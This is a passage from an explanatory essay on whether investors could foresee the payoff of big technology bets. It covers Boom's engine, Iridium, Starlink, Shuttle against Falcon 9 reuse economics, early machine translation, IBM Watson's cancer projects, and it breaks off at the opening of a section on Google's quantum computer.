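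The engine has been the harder problem. Rolls-Royce left Boom's project in 2022, and GE, Safran and Pratt & Whitney declined to take part, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026). They may have doubted whether Boom would sell enough airliners to cover the cost of developing an engine, rather than whether one could be built. Boom decided to develop its own engine.

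In December 2025 Boom Supersonic announced that it would first sell a version of its engine as a gas turbine to power AI data centers. It raised $300 million, and Crusoe, a data center developer, ordered 29 turbines of 42 megawatts each. Boom's chief executive, Blake Scholl, said he had spent ten years looking for "what could be our Starlink", according to Zero G Talent, citing TechCrunch. Boom said on its website that it was on a "self-funded path" to both the turbine and the airliner.

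That depends on the turbine's profit, which nobody knows yet. The aviation site PaxEx.Aero put the Crusoe contract at $1.25 billion and noted that only part of that is profit, while Overture needs billions. It also questioned whether Crusoe could pay, since the order equaled about 90% of its latest funding round. Still, the turbine is a sensible way to reduce the risk, because data centers need power urgently and would run the engine's core for thousands of hours before it carried a passenger. Quartz also saw the turbines as a faster route to revenue than the airliner.

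Boom first ran its prototype engine core on November 21, 2026, in a test that combined the compressor, combustor and high-pressure turbine, according to *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026). Scholl said his team had put the chance of starting the core below 50%, and it ran on the second attempt. Boom had sold its turbines before this test, whereas Starlink grew out of rockets that SpaceX was already flying for paying customers. Boom plans to deliver the first power turbines in mid-2027, about when InternetUA expects the first test of a complete engine, so the schedule leaves little time to fix problems. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October that Boom would miss its 2029 target for the airliner.

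### How Iridium lost $5 billion and survived

In June 1990, the American electronics company Motorola announced Iridium, a network of 77 satellites in low orbit, later cut to 66, that would let people make telephone calls from anywhere on Earth. Each satellite passed calls by radio to its neighbors, so a ship in the middle of an ocean could use the network with no ground station nearby. The system was an engineering success. Twenty launches put the satellites in orbit, and service began in November 1998.

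The Iridium system cost about $5 billion, according to NYU Stern's *Iridium* (2002). By its own account, the company needed a million subscribers in its first year and had 62,000 after nine months (Iridium). It filed for bankruptcy in August 1999.

Iridium's phones cost $3,000 and calls cost $3 to $8 a minute, according to the US National Science Foundation. The phones also needed a clear view of the sky, which made them awkward for business travelers, who spend much of their time indoors. When Motorola's engineers had the idea for the network in 1987, ordinary mobile phones were bulky, expensive and useless in most places. By 1998 they were small and cheap and worked in the cities where Iridium's intended customers went. Dan Colussy, who led the purchase of the bankrupt company, told Smithsonian Magazine that by the time the network opened, "nobody needed it in Paris or London".

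Iridium could not survive its slow start because it was heavily in debt. By March 1999 it had borrowed about $3 billion and had lost nearly $1 billion in two quarters, according to the magazine article *Iridium* (1999). Its loans required it to reach subscriber targets that it had no hope of meeting.

Colussy's group bought Iridium's assets for $25 million, half a percent of the $5 billion they had cost. Repaying $5 billion over ten years with an 8% return would take about $745 million a year, or $12,000 for each of the 62,000 subscribers, before any running costs. Repaying $25 million on the same terms, with the same satellites and subscribers, would take $3.7 million a year, or $60 per subscriber.

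The US government helped the new owners cover their running costs with a two-year contract worth $72 million, almost three times the purchase price. SatNews' *An Iridium Story of Never Say Die* (2009) reports that the company stopped pursuing business travelers and concentrated on industrial customers. A ship's captain or a mining company in the desert has no cheaper mobile network to use, so these customers would pay a high price for a service that travelers in London didn't need.

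Buying satellites for almost nothing proves little about whether customers will pay for a network, because the satellites eventually wear out. Iridium passed the harder test of replacing them in the 2010s, when it ordered new ones for around $3 billion. By then it had "nearly a million" customers, according to the blog Tellus Venture, and it could borrow with support from the French government. The demand that Motorola needed in the first year took about a decade and a half to appear. The original investors had run out of money long before then and recovered less than 1% of their stake.

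### What was different about Starlink

Starlink is much larger than Iridium ever was. It is the main part of SpaceX's Connectivity segment, which had revenue of $11.4 billion and an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Subscribers rose from 10.3 million at the end of March 2026 to 13.6 million at the end of September. The segment's third-quarter revenue was $5.25 billion, 69% more than a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*.

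These profits are strong evidence that customers pay more than the service costs to run, but weaker evidence that investors will recover their capital. The segment's capital spending in 2025 was $4.2 billion, well below its adjusted EBITDA (a measure of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs) of $7.2 billion. But SpaceX books the development of Starship, which is to launch the next generation of Starlink satellites, in its separate Space segment. That research cost $3 billion in 2025, and paying for all of it would have reduced Starlink's operating profit to $1.4 billion. The two segments together spent about $8 billion on capital projects that year, slightly more than their combined adjusted EBITDA. A fast-growing company can reasonably do this, but it means Starlink's investors have not yet shown that they can stop spending and collect their returns.

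Much cheaper launches were one of several things that helped Starlink succeed where Iridium had failed. SpaceX owned the partly reusable Falcon 9 rocket, so it could launch its own satellites at cost. According to the filing, expensive launches had made earlier plans for internet satellites uneconomic.

Demand for Starlink was also easier to predict. Millions of homes already paid for internet access, and many rural ones had only slow connections. Laying cable to remote homes remained expensive, so Starlink's competition there was improving much more slowly than mobile phones had in the 1990s. Like Iridium's later customers, many of Starlink's had few alternatives.

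SpaceX also sold Starlink dishes far below cost until it could make them cheaply, whereas Iridium's customers paid $3,000 for a phone. Starlink then charged a flat monthly fee, while an hour's call on Iridium cost at least $180.

Finally, Starlink could grow in stages. SpaceX launched its first operational satellites in 2019 and opened the service in 2020 with fewer than a thousand in orbit, less than a tenth of today's 11,100. It paid for the early work largely by selling shares to private investors, who couldn't force it into bankruptcy if subscribers came slowly. Money alone would not have been enough. OneWeb, a rival that had also raised billions but had to buy launches from other companies, went bankrupt in March 2020.

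### What investors could have known beforehand

Concorde's backers could have learned most of what they needed to know before spending most of the money. The design determined the number of seats, the range and the fuel consumption. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for months to test the public's tolerance of sonic booms, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could never learn to live with them.

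In February 1967 a member of Parliament asked what each Concorde would cost, including development, at various sales totals from 50 to 300. Those figures and a likely price would have been enough to estimate the break-even point. The minister, John Stonehouse, replied that the development estimate had reached £450 million plus £50 million for contingencies, but he refused to estimate the cost of building each aircraft (Hansard (1967)). In 1974 another minister told Parliament that the government had made no comparable estimates of production costs or profits at the earlier stages. Henderson blamed this sort of failure partly on state engineers who favored the project and controlled the advice that reached ministers.

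Even a minister who had seen the figures might have found it hard to stop Concorde. *A treaty too far* recounts that Britain and France had bound themselves by treaty, and that officials argued withdrawing could cost more than carrying on. The treaty took away the chance to quit after bad news, which is the main financial benefit of paying in stages.

Iridium's investors had a better excuse. Few people in 1990 foresaw how cheap mobile phones would become, and consultants had forecast 42 million customers for the network, according to the entrepreneur Blank (2010). But the evidence against that forecast built up gradually and in public. The number of mobile subscribers worldwide grew from about 11 million in 1990 to about 145 million by the end of 1996, several months before Iridium launched its first satellites. Motorola was selling many of those phones itself. An investor could have asked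 then how many customers would be left if ordinary phones worked in every large city. But a half-finished global network is worth very little, so stopping at that stage would have meant writing off a great deal of work.

The precedents for Starlink were so bad that an investor who looked only at Iridium and its rivals would probably have stayed away. But by 2019 SpaceX could measure what a Falcon 9 launch cost, and anyone could count the homes without good broadband and find out what people paid for it elsewhere. The biggest unknown was whether the company could make the dishes cheaply. SpaceX could find out only by making some, but it could do that before finishing the network.

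Boom's investors will soon have similar evidence about the turbines, once customers start running and paying for them. The airliner's position is closer to Concorde's in 1967, so its backers should ask for the figures that Stonehouse refused to give, along with the price and running costs at which United would take delivery of its 15 aircraft.

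## Reusable rockets: the Space Shuttle and Falcon 9

The Space Shuttle and SpaceX's Falcon 9 both showed that a vehicle could fly again, but only Falcon 9 made launches cheaper. The Shuttle, in service from 1981 to 2011, was a crewed spacecraft that returned from orbit and flew again. Unlike the ministers behind Concorde, NASA paid economists to calculate a break-even point before President Nixon approved the Shuttle in January 1972. With Falcon 9, SpaceX recovers only the booster, the large first stage that lifts the rocket through the atmosphere.

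### The flights that NASA needed

In 1969 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight program, set a goal of putting a pound into orbit for $20 to $50, according to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*. The Saturn V Moon rocket did it for about $1,000. The White House budget office wanted proof that a shuttle would earn 10% a year on its development cost. That August, it calculated a return of 1.5% if the Shuttle made 28 flights a year and 9% if it made 55.

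NASA then hired Mathematica, a firm founded by Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who co-created game theory. Mathematica's first study, in May 1971, examined a fully reusable design that would cost $12.8 billion to develop and equip, and $4.6 million a flight to run. The study assumed 736 flights between 1978 and 1990 and found that 506, or 39 a year, would be enough to break even.

The budget office would not pay for that design, so NASA turned to a cheaper one that threw away its fuel tank on every flight. In *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, Heiss and Morgenstern (1972) put the initial cost at $7.5 billion, including five orbiters (the part that carries the crew). Their lower forecast was 514 flights between 1979 and 1990, about 43 a year, with launch costs that work out to $9.3 million per flight. They concluded that the Shuttle would break even at about 30 flights a year,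 or 25 if the military used it for more of its missions.

Even on these assumptions, the Shuttle would not have made launching cheaper overall. Before interest, development and launches together would have cost about $12.2 billion with either the Shuttle or existing rockets. Nearly all of the $7 billion saving would have come from the satellites. Engineers could make them heavier and simpler, and astronauts could bring them back for repair.

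William Niskanen, who led the budget office's evaluation division, said NASA's flight forecasts "start at a number that strains credibility and go up from there". His colleague Donald Rice called the $4.6 million figure absurd. Niskanen also doubted that satellite makers would abandon the small, reliable designs they had spent years perfecting. Joseph McGolrick, a NASA manager, later recalled that an old satellite was "effectively, garbage", so the owners he knew of had no interest in getting it back.

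According to the National Space Society history, the budget office accepted that NASA could build a reusable spacecraft. It objected on grounds of cost and demand, and a successful first flight could not resolve those objections.

Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, had similar doubts. GAO's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) describes how NASA raised its forecast from 581 flights to 779 in about a year. This and some other changes raised the estimated saving from $5.2 billion to $16 billion. The auditors were not certain that the Shuttle would save anything. NASA had paid Mathematica to make an economic case for the Shuttle, but it replied to GAO that its case did not rest on economics "in the first instance". It said the Shuttle would also keep astronauts flying and do things that other rockets could not, which is a fair defense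 of the program.

### What 135 flights cost

The political scientist Roger Pielke and his colleague Radford Byerly later added up what the United States had spent on the shuttle. *Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke 2011) gives a total of more than $192 billion in 2010 dollars from 1971 to 2010. The table converts the 1972 forecast into 2010 dollars.

| | Forecast in January 1972 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
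| Flights | 514 in 12 years | 135 in 30 years |
| Flights per year | 43 | 4.5 |
| Running cost per flight | about $43 million | about $1.2 billion |
| Cost per flight, including development | about $110 million | about $1.5 billion |

Even with a full load of 65,000 pounds, the Shuttle cost nearly four times as much per pound as the Saturn V, which Mueller had wanted it to undercut.

An overrun in development explains little of this. Pielke and Byerly had concluded in 1992 that the program was only slightly over budget but "severely short in capability". The larger problem was that most of the Shuttle's running costs stayed the same however often it flew. GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993) gives an average cost of $413.5 million a flight for that fiscal year, but NASA estimated that canceling one flight would save only $44.4 million. The rest paid for the staff and facilities that NASA needed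 to fly at all. At eight flights a year, those fixed costs come to about $2.95 billion, so

cost per flight = $2.95 billion / flights per year + $44.4 million

This gives $167 million a flight at 24 flights a year, and $94 million at 60, the most NASA had originally planned. The real figures would have been higher, because the $2.95 billion paid for only enough people and equipment to fly eight or nine times a year.

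Refurbishment was the main reason NASA could not fly the shuttle more often. In 1971 designers expected to prepare a shuttle for its next flight in as little as two weeks, but after the loss of Challenger in 1986 it took about 160 days, according to GAO's *Space Shuttle* (1991). Technicians inspected the bearings and turbines in the main engines after every flight and replaced them after every third. They also waterproofed all of the roughly 24,000 heat-resistant tiles and replaced any that were damaged or missing. With 160 days on the ground between flights, each orbiter could fly about twice a year, and GAO calculated that the fleet of four could make seven or eight flights a year.

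NASA's attempt to fly more often also contributed to the deaths of a crew. The Shuttle made nine flights in 1985, its busiest year, and NASA was aiming for 24 a year. Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission that investigated found that the country's reliance on the Shuttle had put NASA under relentless pressure to raise the flight rate, and that this had stretched the system to its limit.

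The government then stopped using the Shuttle for satellites that an ordinary rocket could launch. About 80% of the payloads on the pre-accident schedule moved to other rockets or never flew, which left even fewer flights over which to spread the fixed costs. Niskanen had been right that the forecast was far too high, though nobody found out how many customers there would have been at $9.3 million a flight.

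### When reuse pays

A reusable rocket saves money only if the saving on hardware exceeds the cost of refurbishing the booster after each flight plus the cost of carrying less payload. The rocket carries less because the booster has to keep some fuel for landing.

Let a new rocket cost 1, of which the booster is 0.6, roughly the share that Musk has given for Falcon 9. The other 0.4 pays for the upper stage and everything else that is new each time. Let n be the number of flights each booster makes, r the cost of refurbishment per flight, and f the share of the payload that the rocket can still carry when it saves fuel for landing. Reuse makes each pound cheaper to launch when

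(0.6/n + r + 0.4) / f < 1

or, with the terms rearranged, when

n > 0.6 / (f − 0.4 − r)

| Refurbishment cost (r) | Share of payload kept (f) | Flights needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.06 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | never |
| 0.06 | 1 | 1.1 |

Flights come in whole numbers, so 4.3 means that reuse starts to save money on the fifth flight. The last row describes a satellite light enough that it doesn't need the lost capacity. Its owner pays for the launch rather than by the pound, so the booster starts to save money on its second flight.

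Small changes in r and f can greatly change the number of flights needed to break even, because that number depends on the narrow gap between f and 0.4 + r. If refurbishment costs 0.2, a rocket that keeps 70% of its payload needs six flights to break even, but one that keeps 60% never can. Two competent engineers could therefore agree that a booster will land safely and still disagree about whether to build it.

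### Ten flights or two

Some experts were optimistic about reuse before SpaceX had landed a booster. The National Academies' *Reusable Booster System* (2012), a review of an American plan for a winged booster, found that discarded hardware made up about 70% of the recurring cost of ordinary rockets. It suggested that a booster able to fly 50 to 100 times might save more than 50%.

United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin that launched most American military satellites, was more doubtful. In April 2016, a week after a Falcon 9 booster first landed on a ship, ULA's chief executive, Tory Bruno, told a conference in Colorado that a booster would need about ten reuses to break even and about 15 to be worth the trouble, according to FlightGlobal. He repeated the figure of ten in 2020 and added that it had to be the average for a whole fleet, which is harder to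 reach because some boosters crash.

Musk disagreed on Twitter that August. He wrote that reuse reduced Falcon 9's payload by less than 40%, and that recovery and refurbishment cost less than 10%. He said that on those figures SpaceX was roughly even after two flights and definitely ahead after three.

If Musk meant 10% of the booster's cost, r is 0.06. Reuse then breaks even at 4.3 flights if the payload loss is the full 40%, which is worse than he said. But if the loss is 30%, which also fits his "less than 40%", it breaks even at 2.5. His answer is therefore plausible for Falcon 9, though SpaceX had not published the numbers needed to check it.

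Bruno said that reusing a booster for free would take only 25% to 30% off the price of a launch, which suggests that boosters accounted for a much smaller share of the cost of ULA's rockets than of Falcon 9's. If the booster is 30% of the cost and landing it reduces the payload by 30%, reuse can't lower the cost per kilogram, even if refurbishment is free. ULA preferred to recover only the engines, by parachute and helicopter, and Bruno thought this would break even after two reuses. The company planned to introduce the system around 2024 on its new Vulcan rocket, but Vulcan did not fly until that year.

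The formula also leaves out the fixed costs of production, which may have mattered more to ULA than any of this. Much of the cost of a booster is the factory and its skilled staff, which a company has to pay for whether it builds ten boosters a year or one. The formula instead assumes that a company that needs a tenth as many boosters will spend a tenth as much on making them.

Suppose a company launches ten times a year and spends 6 units a year building a new booster for each launch. The factory's fixed costs account for 4 units, and materials and other costs that vary with output account for 2. If each booster now flies ten times, the company needs only one a year but still spends 4.2 units. The booster's share of each launch falls from 0.6 to 0.42, whereas the formula predicts 0.06. With r at 0.06 and f at 0.7, each pound of payload costs 26% more to put in orbit than it did with single-use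 boosters. But if the company launches 100 times a year, it still needs ten boosters a year, so the factory stays busy and each pound costs 26% less.

A company that launches more often also recovers the cost of developing reusable rockets sooner. Musk said in 2017 that SpaceX had spent at least $1 billion on learning to reuse boosters. If reuse saves $20 million a flight, it takes 50 flights to earn that back, before any return. SpaceX made 165 launches in 2025, a pace at which 50 flights would take less than four months. ULA made between five and twelve launches a year from 2015 to 2019, so it might have needed five or ten years. Bruno's skepticism was reasonable for a company with ULA's customers, but a poor guide to what a company with many more launches could do.

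### What the reflights showed

On March 30, 2017, SpaceX launched a used Falcon 9 booster for the first time. The booster had landed on the ship a week before Bruno's remarks, and SpaceX had taken almost a year to prepare it. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that refurbishing it had cost substantially less than half as much as a new booster. If the true figure was 40%, then r was 0.24 and, with f at 0.7, reuse would break even at exactly ten flights. The reflight was a technical success, but it was compatible with Bruno's estimate.

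The stronger evidence came from the hundreds of routine flights that followed. On June 8, 2026, booster B1067 flew for the 35th time, carrying 29 Starlink satellites (Spaceflight Now, *SpaceX launches Falcon 9 rocket booster on record-breaking 35th flight*, 2026). Its 37th flight, on August 25, was still the record in early October (Mogg, *SpaceX Just Proved Rocket Reuse Works Better Than Anyone Expected*, 2026). By June, three other SpaceX boosters had flown at least 30 times, and the company was aiming for as many as 40 flights per booster (ArcaMax, 2026).

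SpaceX originally wanted this version of the booster to make ten flights without major refurbishment. Space Daily's *Falcon 9 booster B1067 was originally built around a goal* (2026) compares B1067's record with that of the shuttle Discovery, which made 39 flights in 27 years. The comparison is a little unfair to Discovery, which carried a crew and had to survive the heat of returning from orbit, while a booster falls back from much lower speeds. But Ars Technica's *A Falcon 9 booster turns 5 years old* (2026) notes that B1067 has sometimes flown twice in a month. Outsiders can't see what SpaceX spends on refurbishment, but a team that needs only a couple of weeks between flights is unlikely to be doing anything like the work that the Shuttle required.

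Most of the saving from reusing a booster comes in its first ten flights, so very high flight counts add less than the headlines suggest. The investment site 24/7 Wall St. wrote in *SpaceX Falcon 9 booster completes its 37th flight and landing* (2026) that the latest record pushed SpaceX's cost per launch further below its rivals'. In the formula, going from 36 flights to 37 lowers the average cost by less than 0.05% of the price of a new rocket, or about $22,500 if the rocket costs $50 million. After the first ten flights, most of the remaining cost is the upper stage and the launch itself. SpaceX hopes to reduce that cost with Starship, which is meant to be fully reusable.

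Customers have received only a small part of the saving. SpaceX advertised a Falcon 9 launch for $62 million in 2016, before it had reused a booster, and for about $70 million in 2024, a fall of about 14% after inflation. In 2020 a SpaceX director said that a launch with a used booster cost the company $28 million, and Musk put the cost of one additional launch at $15 million in the best case. These figures are unaudited, but if they are roughly right, SpaceX kept most of the saving. It had little reason to cut prices further because no rival could match its existing prices.

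Falcon 9 was also cheap before it was reusable. In 2016, before any Falcon 9 booster had flown twice, a typical launch of ULA's Atlas V cost upwards of $160 million, according to FlightGlobal, more than two and a half times the advertised price of a Falcon 9. So most of the price difference came from a simpler rocket and cheaper manufacturing. Reuse lowered SpaceX's own costs and allowed it to fly far more often than if it had needed to build a new booster for each launch.

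### NASA and Starlink as customers

B1067 first flew a cargo mission for NASA, carried two crews of astronauts to the International Space Station over the next year, and has mostly launched Starlink satellites since. Similarly, government money helped SpaceX build the rocket, and the company's own satellites then created enough demand for launches.

In 2006 NASA agreed to pay SpaceX $278 million, later raised to $396 million, to help develop Falcon 9 and a cargo capsule. It paid in installments as the company reached agreed milestones. The $1.6 billion contract that saved SpaceX in December 2008 was for 12 cargo deliveries, and NASA signed it a year and a half before Falcon 9 first flew. SpaceX therefore did not succeed on private money alone, as critics point out. But NASA was buying a service it needed, and it got a good price. In 2011 NASA estimated that it would have spent between $1.7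 billion and $4 billion to develop Falcon 9, while SpaceX had spent about $300 million.

Paying customers also made it cheap for SpaceX to learn how to land boosters. The company practiced with boosters that had just done their part in a customer's launch. If one crashed, SpaceX lost only a booster that any other launch company would have dropped in the ocean. The first booster to land on a ship had just helped send cargo to the space station for NASA. The Shuttle program had no similarly cheap way to practice, because every flight carried a crew and an orbiter that NASA needed to bring back safely.

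The rival executives who doubted reuse in 2014 had expected the launch market to stay small. They underestimated SpaceX, but they were roughly right about demand from other customers. About three-quarters of SpaceX's launches in 2025 carried its own Starlink satellites, leaving about 40 for everyone else, including NASA and the military. If each booster makes 20 flights, 40 launches a year require only two new boosters. Without Starlink, SpaceX would have had much the same problem with an idle factory as the company that launches ten times a year.

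Mathematica had also hoped that cheap launches would create their own demand. One version of its 1971 analysis assumed that the government would spend any savings from the Shuttle on more satellites and flights. NASA could not make satellite owners buy more satellites or flights, but SpaceX could create demand by building and launching thousands of its own satellites. This still carried commercial risk, because the return on reusable rockets now depended largely on whether households would pay for satellite internet. Starlink's operating profit suggests that enough of them do.

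## Computing demonstrations: machine translation, Watson, quantum computers and driverless cars

A computer demonstration is harder to judge than a booster landing, because the organizers often choose the problem, and a machine that solves one problem may be useless on another that looks similar. Machine translation, IBM's Watson, quantum computers and driverless cars all attracted money through demonstrations, with very different results.

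### Russian into English in 1954

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian. The operator knew no Russian, and the machine printed English within seconds. The next day, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954) reported in the *New York Times* that there were "no foreseeable limits to the number of words" the machine could store.

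The Georgetown-IBM translation system had 250 words, counting stems and endings separately, and six rules when it was demonstrated in January 1954. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains that each Russian entry had at most two English equivalents, and code numbers determined which one the machine printed and whether it changed the word order. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "coal" or "angle". The machine checked the code on the ending that followed, and printed "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*. The program did not identify nouns, verbs or clauses.

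The team had picked more than 60 sentences to suit these rules. Most were about chemistry, such as "Gasoline is obtained out of crude oil". None contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. Reporters preferred to quote the few on general subjects, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech", but the team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for those sentences.

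The restrictions also explain why the English read so well. The machine never had more than two translations to choose from, and the team had picked ones that sounded natural in the chosen sentences. A larger vocabulary would have removed that advantage.

Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in important fields "five, perhaps three, years hence". He guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd said the company would design a special translating machine, ready in three to five years, according to Hutchins's longer account, *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. Dostert also cautioned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. He called the experiment "a Kitty Hawk of electronic translation", after the place where the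 Wright brothers first flew, which acknowledged that the machine had done little so far but implied that it would lead to much more.

Soviet scientists read about the demonstration, started their own project and had a prototype by early 1956. In June 1956, more than two years after the demonstration, the US National Science Foundation gave Georgetown a grant with funds from the CIA. The Soviet interest seems to have persuaded officials more than the demonstration had, much as companies adopt a technical target because their rivals have. Georgetown's new team of more than twenty researchers studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it. Hutchins thinks Dostert's more important aim had been to attract funds.

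### What human translators charged

By the mid-1960s the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work. The agencies that paid for it asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy appointed a committee under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), named after the committee's initials, compared the US Air Force's machine translation service, whose output human editors corrected, with ordinary translators:

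| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words |
|---|---|
| Translators on the Air Force's staff | $40 |
| Machine with human editors | $36 |
| Contract translators | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | about $22 |

The last of these was a government service that used freelancers working at home. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words, or about $22 per 1,000 Russian words, because 1,000 Russian words make about 1,350 English ones. The committee wrote that the service could do the Air Force's work for less than half the price, but it seems to have compared the $16 with the machine service's $36 per 1,000 Russian words without converting the units. The actual saving was about 40%, still large enough to support the committee's argument. The freelancers' text was also better and came sooner. Their service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days, while the machine service took an average of 109 days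 to deliver a document.

Machine translation without editors would have been cheaper but much less useful. In tests with physics documents, people who read the raw output were 21% slower than those who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Comprehension of the edited output was still 13% lower than that of the human translation.

Demand was weak too. The freelancers' service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 in an average month, so the country had no shortage of translators for machines to relieve. The federal government spent about $13 million a year on translation for all languages. To repay $20 million over ten years with an 8% return, machines would have had to save about $3 million a year, almost a quarter of that spending. That might have seemed a reasonable hope in 1956, but ten years later the machine service still cost more than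 hiring contractors.

ALPAC made one unfair comparison. It printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration next to the output of newer systems and pointed out that the old ones were easier to read. Hutchins objects that the 1954 team had chosen its sentences, while the later systems had to translate whatever scientists had written. But his objection doesn't affect ALPAC's figures for cost, speed or comprehension.

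The committee also found a more limited job that computers did well. The West German armed forces gave translators a computer-made list of the technical terms in each text, in order of appearance. In a test with four translators, work took 66% longer on average without the list, and errors fell by a third with it. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the committee wanted more spending on such aids and on the study of language by computer, but dismissed machine translation itself as having little present or future value.

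The committee was too pessimistic about the distant future. Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, had told it that machine translation was not yet useful without editing, and probably not economical with editing. But he expected that if fully automatic translation proved possible, it would become economical "because of the rapid advances in computer technology". He was arguing from possibility to cost, but with good reason, since computing was getting cheaper every year.

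He was right, although it took about four decades and different methods. Later researchers mostly discarded the handwritten rules that agencies had paid for in the 1950s and 1960s. They had computers learn from millions of existing translations, first with statistics and then with neural networks. Google Translate opened in 2006. In April 2026 Google reported that more than a billion people used its translation tools each month, for about a trillion words. At the Air Force's rate, that would cost $36 billion a month. Most users pay nothing, and Google doesn't publish what the service earns, so outsiders can't tell how profitable it is.

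### Watson's television victory

In February 2011 IBM's computer system Watson beat the two best-known champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. The test was much fairer than the one in 1954 because the show's writers, not IBM, set the questions. Soon afterward, IBM announced that it would offer Watson for medical use. An article on Scientific American's website, *Expert Cancer Care May Soon Be Everywhere, Thanks to Watson*, described a tool at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston that might eventually recommend the best treatment for individual patients across the country, even at hospitals without specialists.

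A quiz question is short and has one correct, already published answer, which Watson looked for in a database of some 200 million pages. A cancer patient's record can run to hundreds of pages, and the question of what to do next may have several defensible answers or no published one. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reports that when IBM tried to model the decisions of lung cancer specialists in New York, some cases had no journal article or guideline with the right answer, so the team had to learn it by watching the doctors.

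Medical records were another obstacle, because hospitals had designed their electronic records largely for administration and they were full of errors. Doctors also write notes for each other, so they leave out what a colleague would know. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Strickland that AI systems of the time could not understand ambiguity in medical text or pick up subtle clues that a doctor would notice (*How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, 2019). Language models have since become much better at this.

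Watson could also stay silent on *Jeopardy!* when it was unsure, since contestants buzz in only if they want to answer. In the final round, where everyone has to answer, it named Toronto in a category about US cities. An adviser in a cancer clinic can't choose the easy patients, and doctors most want advice about the difficult ones.

All this made the medical version expensive to build. Doctors and programmers had to assemble reference material for each disease, enter cases, ask thousands of questions and adjust the system by hand. A version trained on lung cancer was not ready for leukemia, so IBM had to repeat much of the spending for every new product. Investors might have expected a general question-answering machine to require that spending only once.

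### Sixty-two million dollars in Houston

MD Anderson began its Watson project in 2012, but doctors never used the tool to treat patients. A University of Texas audit later found that the center had spent $62.1 million on the project and had skirted the university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). About $39 million went to IBM. Nearly $23 million, more than a third of the total, went to PwC, a consulting firm hired to write a business plan for any products that came out of the project, according to Ars Technica.

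The tool did well in an internal pilot on lung cancer, where its predictions were almost 90% accurate. *Research and Application of Artificial Intelligence Based on Electronic Health Records*, a review of many such systems, reports that the tool had a recall of 0.999 and a precision of 0.88 for lung cancer treatments. It found nearly all the suitable treatments, but about one in eight of its suggestions was unsuitable. A doctor would have had to check every suggestion, which reduces the time the tool could save.

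Then MD Anderson changed its medical records software, and the tool couldn't work with the new system. The tool's information on drugs and clinical trials also went out of date. IBM ended its support in September 2016.

People disagree about how much of this was Watson's fault. Engadget (2017) noted that doctors had been impressed, and it blamed the constant changes of focus and technology, including a switch from leukemia to lung cancer. The audit found that the center had paid invoices whether or not it had received the services, and had spent donations it hadn't received. Lynda Chin, who led the project, disputed the auditors' objectivity. Better management might have saved the project, but hospitals often replace their software and medical knowledge changes constantly, so someone would still have had to pay to keep any such product up to date.

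IBM had more commercial success with another product, Watson for Oncology, which it developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. IBM told Fortune that 230 hospitals were using its cancer and genomics products by mid-2018, and that the products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. But Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported that Watson for Oncology's treatment advice came from doctors' instructions on how to treat particular kinds of patient, rather than from new findings in the data.

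Researchers mostly tested Watson by checking how often it agreed with hospital doctors. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 review, covers 26 such studies, in which agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement was usually lower for older patients, advanced cancers and hospitals that couldn't get the recommended drugs. Neither end of this range is a strong reason to buy Watson, because doctors learn little from a system that nearly always agrees with them, and if it often disagrees, the agreement rate doesn't show who is right.

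By 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects, according to the medical marketing magazine MM+M. IBM had meanwhile spent about $4 billion buying companies that held health data (Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*). The health business had revenue of about $1 billion a year but reportedly made no profit (SiliconANGLE's *IBM sells assets from Watson Health business to Francisco Partners* (2022)). Some of that revenue probably came from customers the acquired companies already had.

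In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the health data assets to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The buyer got the data and the existing customers. The deal did not include Watson's core technology, which had won the quiz, according to *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm* (Ridley, 2022). If the reported price is roughly right, IBM got back about a quarter of what it had paid for the companies, not counting what it spent on Watson itself.

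### Google's quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. It could solve a few kinds of problem in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. In October 2019 Google announced that its 53-qubit chip, Sycamore, had taken 200 seconds to do a calculation that would take the world's most powerful supercomputer 10,000 years. The calculation sampled the output of a random series of operations. Google had chosen it because it was hard for ordinary computers, and nobody had a practical use for the answer.

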